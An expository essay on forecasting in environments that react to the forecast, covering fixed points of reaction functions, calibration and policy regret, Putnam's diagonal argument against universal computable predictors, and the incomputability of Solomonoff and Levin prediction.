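# Predicting a world that reacts to the prediction: impossibility results and ways around them

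## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts can change what they predict. If a newspaper puts a bank's chance of collapse at 60%, depositors may read the forecast and empty their accounts. Forecasts of elections and share prices carry the same risk. Most forecasts, such as an astronomer's calculation of Jupiter's position next year, have a negligible effect on what they predict. A *reactive environment* is a process whose next outcome may depend on the forecast just made, or on the program that makes the forecasts. British philosophers argued over such processes in the 1960s and 1970s, statisticians took them up in the 1980s, and computer scientists still publish new results about them. Some of these results prove that no predictor can succeed against every reactive environment. Others give methods that do succeed, usually by changing what the environment may know or how forecasts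 are scored. Both kinds of result raise the question of what counts as a good prediction when the prediction helps cause the outcome.

Suppose a town's only weather office publishes a probability of rain every evening, and the next day it rains if that probability was below 50% and stays dry otherwise. If the office publishes 30%, the chance of rain is 100%. If it publishes 50% or 70%, the chance of rain is 0%. Whatever the office publishes, its forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) uses the same rule for an event that a person controls.

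If a town's weather always did the opposite of the evening forecast, a resident who read the forecast and kept quiet could predict the weather correctly every day. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2010) bases its account on this difference between a predictor outside the system, whose prediction does not affect it, and an embedded predictor, whose prediction is a physical event with consequences. In the paper's yes-or-no version, the embedded predictor must print a number $P$ equal to the later action $A$, but the other party does the opposite of whatever it reads. The predictor therefore has to solve $P = \text{not-}P$, which has no solution. More knowledge does not help. If the predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no answer, everyone, including the predictor, can work out that the action will be 1, but printing 1 would make the action 0. The other party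 does not need free will or even a mind, since a few lines of code can reverse the prediction. On this account, Jupiter is easy to predict because it is, for practical purposes, uncoupled from the predictor.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make a similar distinction for agents in general. Someone playing a video game is outside the game and can in principle hold all of it in mind. An *embedded agent*, of which the weather office is a very simple example, is smaller than the world it models and part of it, so a full model would have to include the agent's own predictions.

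### The order of moves

The theory mostly deals with a repeated game, which *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) sets out in its standard form. On each of $T$ days, a forecaster states a probability $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and then an outcome $x_t$ arrives (1 for rain, 0 for dry). The forecaster can consult all earlier forecasts and outcomes. The setup includes no assumptions about seasons or chance, so a guarantee must hold for any outcomes that an opponent, usually called the adversary or Nature, can produce. The adversary represents the worst case and need not be malicious.

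A great deal then turns on what the outcome may depend on.

- The whole sequence may be fixed before the first day. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, call this the oblivious setting. No forecast made during play can alter any outcome.
- Today's outcome may depend on all earlier forecasts and outcomes, but not on today's forecast. This is the adaptive setting, and it amounts to both sides moving at the same moment.
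- Today's outcome may depend on today's forecast too. Foster and Hart call forecasts in this position *leaky*. The rain town belongs here.

How much these settings differ depends on the forecaster. A *deterministic* forecaster assigns one number to each possible record. A *randomized* forecaster assigns a probability distribution to each record and draws the day's number from it, so it might publish either 30% or 60% after the same run of weather. In the version of the game that *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) writes out move by move, Nature knows the distribution but not the draw, and only this keeps a randomized forecast hidden from Nature.

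A deterministic forecaster has no such protection. The same program run on the same record gives the same number, so anyone with a copy of the program can compute today's forecast before the office releases it. Keeping the forecast secret until then therefore doesn't help, since, as Foster and Hart remark, it makes no difference whether the other side observes the forecast or computes it.

Even a sequence fixed in advance can defeat a forecaster, because whoever fixes it can run the forecaster's program first. Suppose the office uses Laplace's rule: add one to the number of wet days so far, and divide by the number of days so far plus two. On day one the rule gives 1/2, so the town's weather is set to dry. After one dry day the rule gives 1/3, so day two is wet. The next forecasts are 1/2 (dry), 2/5 (wet), 1/2 (dry), 3/7 (wet), and so on. The weather simply alternates, and the list can be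 written before the first forecast is made, yet Laplace's rule is never on the right side of 50%. Ji and Gu use the same method against randomized forecasters, simulating the forecaster's average prediction to turn an adaptive opponent into a sequence written down beforehand. Each such sequence is built to defeat one particular program, and a different forecaster might predict it easily.

The trick requires a *computable* predictor, meaning that some finite program, given any finite record, prints the forecast and stops after finitely many steps. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so a program that needs a billion years per forecast qualifies, but it does exclude some well-defined rules. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes one such rule, a weighted mixture of all computable probability models of binary sequences. Its forecasts converge to the right ones on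 every computable pattern, but no program can carry it out, so a computable environment cannot simulate it. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can converge to the right forecasts on every computable pattern.

### Reaction functions and fixed points

If the outcome depends only on today's forecast, the environment is described by a *reaction function* $g$, where $g(p)$ is the probability of rain after the forecast $p$ is published. A forecast with $g(p) = p$ is called a *fixed point* because it is still correct after everyone has read it.

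In a town with a milder reaction, $g(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$. A low forecast again makes rain more likely, but only somewhat. Publishing 20% produces a 68% chance of rain, and publishing 80% produces a 32% chance. Setting $p = 0.8 - 0.6p$ gives $1.6p = 0.8$, so 50% is the only forecast that is correct when published. The office could find it by trial. If it starts at 20% and each time publishes the probability that its last forecast produced, it moves through 68%, 39.2%, 56.5% and 46.1%, and the distance from 50% is multiplied by 0.6 at every step.

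Any continuous reaction function $g$ would give this town a fixed point. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function on an interval takes every value between its values at the two ends. The difference $g(p) - p$ is at least 0 at $p = 0$ and at most 0 at $p = 1$, so it must equal 0 somewhere on the interval. With more than two possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities, and a fixed point exists by Brouwer's theorem: every continuous map of a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves at least one point in place. Rummens and Cuypers regard solvable cases of $P = f(P)$ as exceptional, but a solution always exists when the forecasts are probabilities and the reactions are continuous.

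The theorem does not apply to the original town because its reaction function is discontinuous. The function equals 1 below 50% and 0 from there on, so it jumps from above the line $g(p) = p$ to below it without touching the line. If the chance of rain instead falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%, then 50% is a fixed point. But an office that publishes 49.5% faces a 75% chance of rain, and correcting the forecast by trial and error moves it further from 50%. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one or ensure that a slightly rounded version will be accurate.

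There can also be too many. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI system that predicts a bank run, where the probability of a run after forecast $p$ is

$$g(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Between 10% and 60% the reaction is lower than the forecast (30% yields 24.6%), and between 60% and 90% it is higher (70% yields 71.8%), so repeated correction moves the forecast towards 10% in the first range and 90% in the second. A newspaper would be accurate whether it printed 10% or 90%, but the results for the bank would differ, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them. If the change in $g$ is always at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of the change in the forecast, Banach's fixed-point theorem rules out more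 than one fixed point. The milder town, with its slope of 0.6, meets this condition.

### What success could mean

The strictest requirement is that forecasts converge to the truth. In Sterkenburg's formulation, forecasts for a definite sequence must approach 1 on days when a 1 occurs and 0 on other days, while forecasts for a random source must approach the source's probabilities. In a reactive environment, those probabilities are $g(p_t)$ and change with the forecast, so forecasts can converge to the truth only by converging to a fixed point of $g$. The rain town has no fixed point, so forecasts there cannot meet this requirement.

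A more modest idea is to compare the forecaster's cumulative loss with that of its rivals. Under the usual logarithmic loss, each forecast adds $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened, so if it rains, an 80% forecast of rain adds 0.32 bits and a 20% forecast adds 2.32. The forecaster's *regret* is its cumulative loss minus a rival's. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that a mixture of predictors has regret of at most $-\log_2 w(i)$ relative to any member $i$ of its pool, where $w(i)$ is that member's initial weight. For a member with an initial weight of 1/1024, the regret is thus at most 10 bits on any sequence. The bound holds even against an adversary that reads the forecasts.

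Regret is harder to interpret against such an adversary. After ten days of the alternating weather above, Laplace's rule has lost 11.4 bits, while a rival forecasting "dry, wet, dry, wet" with certainty has lost nothing. But if the office had published the rival's forecasts, the 0% chance of rain on the first evening would have brought rain, making the logarithmic loss infinite. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) make this objection in general in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Ordinary regret compares the player with a rival whose choices have no effect on the environment, which reacts only to the player. An algorithm can even keep its regret low by provoking reactions that increase its rivals' losses. They propose *policy regret*, which instead assigns each rival the loss it would have suffered had it played from the start.

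Policy regret is the better measure, but it is harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds against every environment with unlimited memory. Such an environment may impose higher losses in every later round after one particular opening move, and the player cannot know in advance which move that is. If the environment remembers only a bounded number of rounds, an algorithm can guarantee slower growth by repeating each choice long enough for the reaction to settle. Work on strategic opponents, such as *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), now uses policy regret as its benchmark.

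*Calibration* drops rivals altogether and checks forecasts against frequencies: of the days given 30%, about 30% should see rain. For each forecast value $c$, let $n(c)$ be the number of days on which the forecaster used it and $\bar{x}(c)$ the share of those days that were wet. Foster and Hart's score after $T$ days is

$$K_T = \sum_c \frac{n(c)}{T}\,\bigl|\bar{x}(c) - c\bigr|,$$

the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by use. Say a forecaster gives 30% on 60 days, of which 24 are wet, and 80% on 40 days, of which 30 are wet. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the score is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. A calibrated forecaster drives the score towards zero as the days go by.

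A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. On alternating weather, a constant forecast of 50% has a perfect calibration score of zero after any even number of days, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Perfect calibration is impossible in the rain town, where no sequence of published forecasts can score below 0.5. A constant 50% keeps the town dry and scores 0.5, while Laplace's rule scores 0.54 after ten days.

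A randomized forecaster can guarantee a calibration score near zero, whatever the weather, if the forecast and the weather are chosen at the same time, but not if its random draw is revealed before the weather is settled. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2022) compare this to a two-person zero-sum game, in which an optimal random strategy stops being optimal once the opponent learns the result of the draw.

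*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) tests forecasts with money instead. A gambler named Skeptic starts with one unit of capital and treats $p_t$ as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Skeptic buys or sells $s_t$ tickets, gains $s_t(x_t - p_t)$, and must never risk going into debt. If Skeptic grows rich, the forecasts count as bad. The test is fair because, if the probabilities are correct, the chance of ever multiplying the capital by $C$ is at most $1/C$. In the rain town, a Skeptic who knows the rule buys tickets when the forecast is below 50% and sells them otherwise. This Skeptic can at least double the capital every day, multiplying it by at least 1,024 in ten days.

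Vovk and colleagues then change the order of play. Skeptic must commit to a betting rule before seeing the price, and the size of the bet must vary continuously with the price. The forecaster can now choose a price at which Skeptic bets nothing. If no such price exists, Skeptic either buys at every price or sells at every price, and the forecaster prevents any profit by setting the price at 1 for a buyer or 0 for a seller. Skeptic's capital therefore never grows, even in the rain town, where the same forecasts still have a calibration score of at least 0.5.

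## Putnam's sequence, which defeats any computable predictor

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that for every computable predictor, some program prints a sequence of 0s and 1s that the predictor never learns. The alternating weather that defeats Laplace's rule is one such sequence. Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a project to define how strongly any given evidence supports any given hypothesis. He reasoned that if a single correct definition existed, a machine that used it to predict would be the "cleverest possible" learning machine, and he set out to show that no such machine can exist.

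Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, presents the argument as a conflict between two demands on a universal predictor. The predictor should be reliable, meaning that its probabilities for the next bit converge to the truth on every computable sequence, and it should be computable. Putnam thought both demands reasonable. In his view, scientists would sooner or later spot any pattern that a program can print, so a formal version of their reasoning should do the same, and a rule that no program can carry out hardly counts as a method.

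### The proof

Write $p(1 \mid x)$ for the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 after the record $x$. The probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than 1/2. Start with an empty record, run the predictor, and append a bit to which it gives at most 1/2, choosing 1 if there is a tie. Then run the predictor on the longer record and do the same again:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(1 \mid x_1 \dots x_t) \le \tfrac12, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

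If the predictor is computable, each run stops, so a program can keep extending the sequence indefinitely, which makes the sequence computable. But the predictor never gives more than 1/2 to the bit that comes next, so its probabilities never converge to the truth. Therefore, no computable predictor is reliable. Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*, which uses any given predictor to build a sequence that contradicts it at every step.

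The predictor's regret also grows at least linearly. At each step it assigns probability at most 1/2 to the actual outcome, which adds at least one bit of logarithmic loss. After $t$ steps it has lost at least $t$ bits, while a predictor with the sequence built in has lost none.

Against Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability $(k+1)/(t+2)$ after $t$ bits of which $k$ were 1s, the construction runs as follows.

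| Record so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence alternates like the weather in the rain town, but starts with a 1 because of how ties are broken. The forecasts approach 1/2, the correct share of 1s, but a rule that only counts bits cannot detect their order. After 100 bits, its total loss is 103 bits, slightly more than a constant forecast of 50% would give. Another rule, which predicts 1 first and then always the opposite of the last bit, gets the whole sequence right.

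Carnap replied that he would consider only laws of finite span, in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. He thought no physicist would take seriously a law such as Putnam's example, in which the prime-numbered positions are red. The restriction would exclude many defeating sequences, but Laplace's rule would still fail on alternation, which is a law of finite span because each bit depends only on the one before.

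Adding the missing pattern to the predictor only changes which sequence defeats it. Suppose a new predictor gives half its initial weight to Laplace's rule and half to an alternating rule that predicts 101010… with certainty. It does very well on that sequence, and after ten bits it gives the next 1 a probability of 99.98%. But it gives an opening 1 a probability of 3/4, so its own defeating sequence opens with a 0. That 0 rules out the alternating rule, which leaves only Laplace's rule, and the sequence continues 01101010…. Adding this sequence too would produce a third predictor, which yet another sequence would defeat.

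Putnam believed that working scientists could avoid this problem by listing hypotheses in the order people propose them and predicting with the first one that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that no program can list exactly the computable hypotheses, so a complete list has to come from outside the method, such as from human inspiration. A Bayesian with access to the same list would do just as well. If the list is instead part of the method, the diagonal argument applies to the method and list together.

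### The predictor inside the sequence

One might hope that defeating sequences are monstrous things that no real predictor would ever meet. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that they need not be. He measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does the job, usually known as Kolmogorov complexity and written $K$. His predictors output a definite bit instead of a probability, and they learn a sequence if they eventually stop making mistakes. For every such predictor $p$ there is a computable sequence $\omega$ on which $p$ is wrong at every step, with

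$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c,$$

where the constant $c$ is the same for all predictors. The reason is that the program for the sequence contains the predictor. Around it sits a short loop that runs the predictor on the record, flips the answer, appends the flipped bit and starts over. If the predictor takes a million bits to write down and the loop takes 500, then 1,000,500 bits are enough for the sequence. They may be far more than enough, as with Laplace's rule, whose defeating sequence needs only an instruction to alternate.

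Randomizing the predictor doesn't help. Legg points out that the loop can simulate the predictor to estimate its odds as accurately as necessary, then append the bit it is less likely to predict. This keeps the predictor's success rate close to that of guessing. Philip Dawid used the same idea in 1985 to produce sequences on which a given forecaster is not even calibrated.

A powerful predictor therefore cannot be simple. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than $n$. That sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about $n$. Legg also shows that predictors of roughly this size exist. One of them stores the number of programs of length up to $n$ that go on printing forever. It runs all programs up to that length in parallel until the stored number of them have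 printed enough bits, then predicts using the first one whose output matches the sequence so far. The predictor needs the stored number, which cannot be worked out by watching the sequence. Legg also proves that for any consistent formal system there is a limit on $n$ beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. He puts the limit at around $n = 1000$ for reasonable choices of system.

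A predictor can also be safe from an environment that lacks the computing time to run it. Legg describes a small program that, after $n$ bits, runs every program of length up to $n$ for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts the next bit of the first one that matches the record. It learns every sequence for which some program needs fewer than $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th bit when $n$ is large, so any sequence that defeats it must be slower to compute. An astronomer with a large computer may be safe from a simple process for this reason, but an embedded agent is smaller than its world and cannot count on this protection.

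### One predictor or all of them

Putnam's theorem shows that for each computable predictor, some computable sequence defeats it. The sequence may differ from one predictor to the next. No single computable sequence defeats every computable predictor, because any program that prints a sequence can be turned into a predictor for it. The predictor counts the bits so far, runs the program until it has printed one more bit than that, and forecasts that last bit.

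Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, stresses that a predictor must give probability zero to its own defeating sequence but may give positive probability to another predictor's. If a defeating sequence has a 1 wherever the forecast is tied, then a forecaster who always says 50% is defeated by the simple sequence 1111…. Laplace's rule learns this sequence, and after a hundred 1s it gives the next 1 a probability of 101/102.

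Defeating many predictors at once is possible but takes more computation. For any $n$, Legg constructs one computable sequence that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn. He builds a predictor that always copies whichever of the short ones has made the fewest mistakes so far, then takes the sequence that contradicts it at every step. Each step adds a mistake to the short predictor that was being copied. Since there are only finitely many short predictors, every one ends up making infinitely many mistakes. The sequence's complexity is only slightly more than $n$ bits, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computation.

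A fixed sequence must be incomputable to make every computable predictor err infinitely often. Any incomputable sequence does this, because if a computable predictor made no mistakes after some point, a program could compute the sequence by storing the bits up to that point and using the predictor for the rest.

This limit does not apply to the rain town, because the town's weather depends on the forecaster. Putnam's sequence is the weather that the town's rule produces when the forecaster is one particular program.

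### Solomonoff's mixture

Ray Solomonoff, working independently of Putnam, published a proposal in 1964 for an optimum system of prediction. One of his models was the mixture of all computable probability models. Each model $\mu_i$ is a computable *measure*: it gives every finite string a probability, and the probabilities of $x0$ and $x1$ add up to the probability of $x$. The mixture is a weighted average,

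$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x),$$

with positive weights that add up to at most 1. Its forecast of a 1 after the record $x$ is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. Models that gave high probability to the record gain influence, and models that gave it low probability lose influence. In the usual version, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also uses, model number $i$ has weight $2^{-K(i)}$, so models with shorter descriptions start with more.

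The bound of $-\log_2 w(i)$ on the mixture's regret follows in one line. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so $\xi(x) \ge w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$ for each model $i$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) \;-\; \log_2 w(i).$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss on $x$, and the first term on the right is the model's. If the sequence is computable, one of the models predicts it with certainty and has zero loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most $-\log_2 w(i)$. If that model's weight is 1/1024, the limit is 10 bits over the whole infinite sequence. The mixture's loss grows by at least 1 bit each time it gives the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most ten times.

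The same bound shows why no program can compute the mixture. If one could, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence on which the mixture lost at least one bit at every step. Some model in the pool, with positive weight, would predict that sequence with certainty. If its weight were 1/1024, the mixture would lose at least 11 bits in 11 steps, but the bound would cap its loss at 10. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this contradiction in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* to prove that the standard form of Solomonoff's prior is incomputable.

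An attempt to program the mixture would fail at listing the models. Many programs look like measures but run forever on some inputs, and no general method can tell them apart from real measures. Suppose a program could list all the functions $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$ on whole numbers that always return an answer. Then the function $g(i) = f_i(i) + 1$ would also always return an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list, so the list would be incomplete. No program can list all the computable measures, for a similar reason.

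Even if one accepts an incomputable predictor, it is reliable only on computable patterns. In 1985 the statistician Mark Schervish joked that nature was not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Sterkenburg considers a reply that assumes nothing about nature, in which the models in the pool stand for prediction methods instead of possible worlds. Statisticians can only use methods they can compute, so the pool contains every method they could use, and the regret bound holds on any sequence. The mixture would then do nearly as well as any of those methods, even if nature were incomputable. But the mixture is itself incomputable, so statisticians couldn't use it, and the reply limited the pool to methods they could use.

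### Levin's wider class

Around 1970, Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, developed a more rigorous version of Solomonoff's idea that seemed to avoid the problem. He allowed programs that give no output for some inputs. This might work because if $f_i(i)$ may be undefined, then $g(i)$ from above may be undefined as well, and $g$ can be on the list without contradiction. A program can list all programs, including those that sometimes give no output, although it can't list exactly those that always give one.

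Suppose a machine reads random bits and prints a sequence. It always prints a 1 first. If its first random bit is 0, it then keeps printing 1s forever. Otherwise, it prints nothing more. The probability that its output starts with 1 is 1, but the probability that it starts with 11 is only 1/2, and the probability that it starts with 10 is 0. The remaining 1/2 is the probability that the machine prints nothing after the first 1. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a *semimeasure*.

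The semimeasures in Levin's class are also *semicomputable*, meaning that a program can produce lower bounds that never fall and that approach the true value, though in general nobody can tell how close they are. This class contains universal members, which give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. One such member is $M(x)$, the probability that a universal computer, which can run any program, produces output starting with $x$ when fed random bits. $M$ is thus a mixture of everything in its class and also belongs to the class, whereas a mixture of all computable measures cannot itself be computable.

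Levin's approach does not satisfy Putnam's demands even if "computable" is weakened to "semicomputable", because its predictions are not semicomputable, as Leike and Hutter proved. A prediction is a ratio, $M(x1)/M(x)$, and a program can compute only lower bounds for the numerator and denominator. If the bounds are 0.10 and 0.20, the estimated ratio is 50%. More computing might raise the denominator's bound to 0.25, which lowers the estimate to 40%, and then raise the numerator's bound to 0.15, which brings the estimate up to 60%.

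Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof, which is essentially Putnam's original argument. Assume that a program could approximate the forecasts from below. An environment could then confirm that the forecast of a 1 is above 1/2, because one of the rising lower bounds would eventually pass 1/2. It could never confirm that the forecast is below 1/2, since the bounds might still rise, so it couldn't do the opposite of the forecast at every step. But it can wait:

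1. Consider longer and longer runs of 1s, approximating the forecasts for all of them in parallel, until one run is found after which the forecast of another 1 is above 1/2. There must be such a run, because the predictor is reliable and an endless run of 1s is computable.
2. Print that run, followed by a 0.
3. Look for a further run of 1s after which the forecast is again above 1/2, print it and another 0, and continue in the same way.

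The resulting sequence is computable, yet infinitely often a 0 occurs after the predictor has given 1 a probability above 1/2. This contradicts the predictor's reliability, so its forecasts cannot be semicomputable. Against Laplace's rule, this procedure produces 101010…, as the earlier one did.

The forecasts are still *limit computable*, meaning that some program prints a series of estimates that converges to the right forecast. But the estimates can move in either direction, and the program gives no error bound at any stage.

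### Stronger oracles

Perhaps limit-computable predictors should count as possible methods too. To be universal among them, a predictor would have to learn every limit-computable sequence. Limit-computable functions are exactly those that a program could compute with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. With this oracle, the environment can run any limit-computable predictor and always choose the bit to which it gives the lower probability, as in Putnam's proof. The resulting sequence is limit computable, but the predictor never learns it.

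A more powerful oracle does not help the predictor, because the environment can use it too. If an oracle makes a mixture computable, it also makes the mixture's defeating sequence computable. Sterkenburg notes that the two diagonal proofs together cover every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard series of increasingly strong oracles. Reflective versions of Solomonoff induction avoid the need for ever stronger ones by using an oracle that may answer at random exactly when a definite answer would produce a contradiction.

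One could also define the possible methods as exactly those that come from Levin's semimeasures. The Solomonoff-Levin predictor is then as good as any possible method, up to a constant. Sterkenburg objects that this definition is unnatural. The objection seems right, because the definition is tailored to the result it is supposed to support and includes predictors that nobody could use to issue a forecast by a deadline.

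### A predictor that may stay silent

A computable method can predict surprisingly well if it is allowed not to answer. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a result that Karlis Podnieks published in 1975. The predictor uses a numbered list of all programs. Given a record of $n$ bits, it runs the programs numbered up to $\log_2 n$ in parallel, looks for one that reproduces the record and prints a next bit, and forecasts that bit. If it never finds one, it runs forever and gives no forecast.

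Suppose program number 10 generates the true sequence. Once the record has 1,024 bits, that program is among the candidates, so the search always succeeds from then on. Each wrong forecast permanently eliminates a program, so the predictor makes at most about $\log_2 n$ wrong forecasts in the first $n$ bits. After a million bits, it has failed at most about 1,044 times, or roughly 0.1% of the time, counting both wrong forecasts and bits it didn't forecast. The error rate goes to zero on every computable sequence.

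This doesn't contradict Putnam. A program that outputs the opposite of each forecast has to wait for the forecast, so if the predictor gives no forecast, the program hangs and never finishes its sequence. This protection disappears if the predictor has to answer every time. Belot proves that no such predictor can even do better than random guessing, in the long run, on every computable sequence. A weather office with a nightly deadline would therefore gain nothing from a predictor that may never answer, since it could not tell a slow forecast from one that will never arrive.

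Belot also shows that a computable Bayesian can imitate the silent predictor while always giving a probability. Its forecast starts at 1/2 and, if the search finds an answer at step $k$, moves toward that answer by $1/10^{k+1}$. If the search takes a thousand steps, the forecast differs from 1/2 by only $1/10^{1001}$. These forecasts lean the right way on nearly all days, but they are too close to 1/2 to help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

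### An ideal to approximate

Many researchers accept that Solomonoff induction is incomputable but still see it as the ideal that real systems should approach. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for induction systems. Leike and Hutter cite its strong guarantee that if a predictor that knows the true computable source makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's is expected to make $E$ errors plus a number on the order of $\sqrt{E}$. They also say such an ideal must at least be limit computable, since an ideal that nobody can approximate would be useless. Solomonoff's predictor is limit computable because one can stop the computation at any time and use the current estimate, which will be close to the correct value if the program has run long enough, although nobody knows how long that is.

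Sterkenburg, writing in 2026, sees little value in the advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor. A forecaster has to decide each day when to stop computing. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's theorem applies to it. If no program can make the decision, the ideal was never within reach. The advice also doesn't rule out any computable predictor, because there are infinitely many universal computers to choose from, and one can always design one that makes a given predictor count as an approximation. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, and recommends studying the assumptions that every real learning method has to make.

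Neth adds that two standard defences of the ideal conflict. Defenders answer the objection that different universal computers give different forecasts by saying that the forecasts almost surely converge as data accumulates. To the objection that the forecasts are incomputable, they reply that computable approximations exist. But these approximations need not converge with one another. One may give zero probability to a sequence to which a second gives positive probability. A theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart then implies that the second must give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement on the same evidence.

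Sterkenburg is right about the question Putnam raised. The impossibility is a theorem, and weakening the demands has not avoided it. The case against approximation is less complete, because part of the guarantee survives. An equally weighted mixture of 1,000 predictors that are known to halt is computable, and on any sequence it loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them. But it has no guarantee about patterns outside the pool. Logical inductors, which are also computable, have a comparable limit, because they are protected only against efficient traders.

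How much the missing guarantee matters depends on where the sequences come from. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an approximation can keep its average performance across tasks while doing substantially worse on individual ones. A good average may be enough if the process generating the sequences doesn't react to the predictor. But an environment that can run the predictor can search for tasks on which the predictor does badly and present only those.

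## Weather that contradicts the forecast, and the forecaster who randomizes

Putnam's sequences keep a predictor's forecasts from converging to the truth, but calibration is a weaker requirement. A forecaster who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather might still be calibrated, with rain falling on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. In 1982, Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that every coherent Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated, but by 1985 it was clear that every such forecaster could be badly miscalibrated.

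### Certain of being calibrated

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability distribution $\Pi$ over all possible weather sequences. Each evening, the forecaster publishes the probability of rain under $\Pi$, given the weather so far. The forecaster's probabilities are *coherent* if no combination of bets that the forecaster considers fair is sure to lose money, which requires them to obey the usual laws of probability.

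Suppose an inspector picks out some days for a test. The inspector's rule may use the past weather and tonight's forecast, but it must decide whether to include tomorrow before tomorrow's weather arrives. Let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast on the chosen days up to day $k$, and $p_k$ the share of those days that were wet. Dawid's theorem states that if the rule picks infinitely many days, then

$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0 \quad \text{with } \Pi\text{-probability } 1.$$

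An inspector who picks the days with forecasts close to 30% is testing ordinary calibration, so the forecaster expects to pass. The proof uses the fact that, under $\Pi$, each day's error (the outcome minus the forecast) averages zero given everything known the evening before. The running total of errors therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where choosing which rounds to play gives no edge.

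Dawid found the theorem troubling. Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature that the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded the named temperature 80 times. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of this happening 80 or more times is about one in two billion, the same as the chance of 80 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Most people would conclude that the forecasts run too low and start adding a few degrees. But a coherent forecaster cannot do this, because each forecast already takes the whole record into account. The forecaster has to blame bad luck and carry on. Dawid thought that no realistic forecaster would be so confident, and he considered whether some special distribution might justify that confidence by being calibrated on every possible sequence. He called this doubtful but not impossible.

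### Two classes of days

It is impossible, as Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, a one-page article of 1985. His weather follows a reaction function with no fixed point:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac12 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12, \\ 1 - x & \text{if } x > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

The chance of rain after a forecast of $a$ is $f(a)$, which never equals $a$. For example, the chance is 80% after a forecast of 30%, and 30% after a forecast of 70%. If the forecaster uses $a$ repeatedly, the share of wet days among the days with that forecast approaches $f(a)$ instead of $a$.

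Dawid's comment on the article led to the same conclusion, and the rain town's rule gives a version in which the weather involves no chance. It rains if the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. The inspector sorts the days into a low class, with forecasts below 50%, and a high class, with forecasts of 50% or more. Every day in the low class is wet, although the average forecast there is below 50%. Every day in the high class is dry, although the average forecast there is at least 50%. At least one class contains infinitely many days, and the gap between its average forecast and its share of wet days never falls below 50 percentage points. The inspector needs only the forecast to sort the days, so this is one of the tests that the forecaster was certain of passing.

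Laplace's rule fails in this way when wet and dry days alternate. It passes a test that lumps all days together, but it forecasts a chance of rain below 50% before every wet day and exactly 50% before every dry day.

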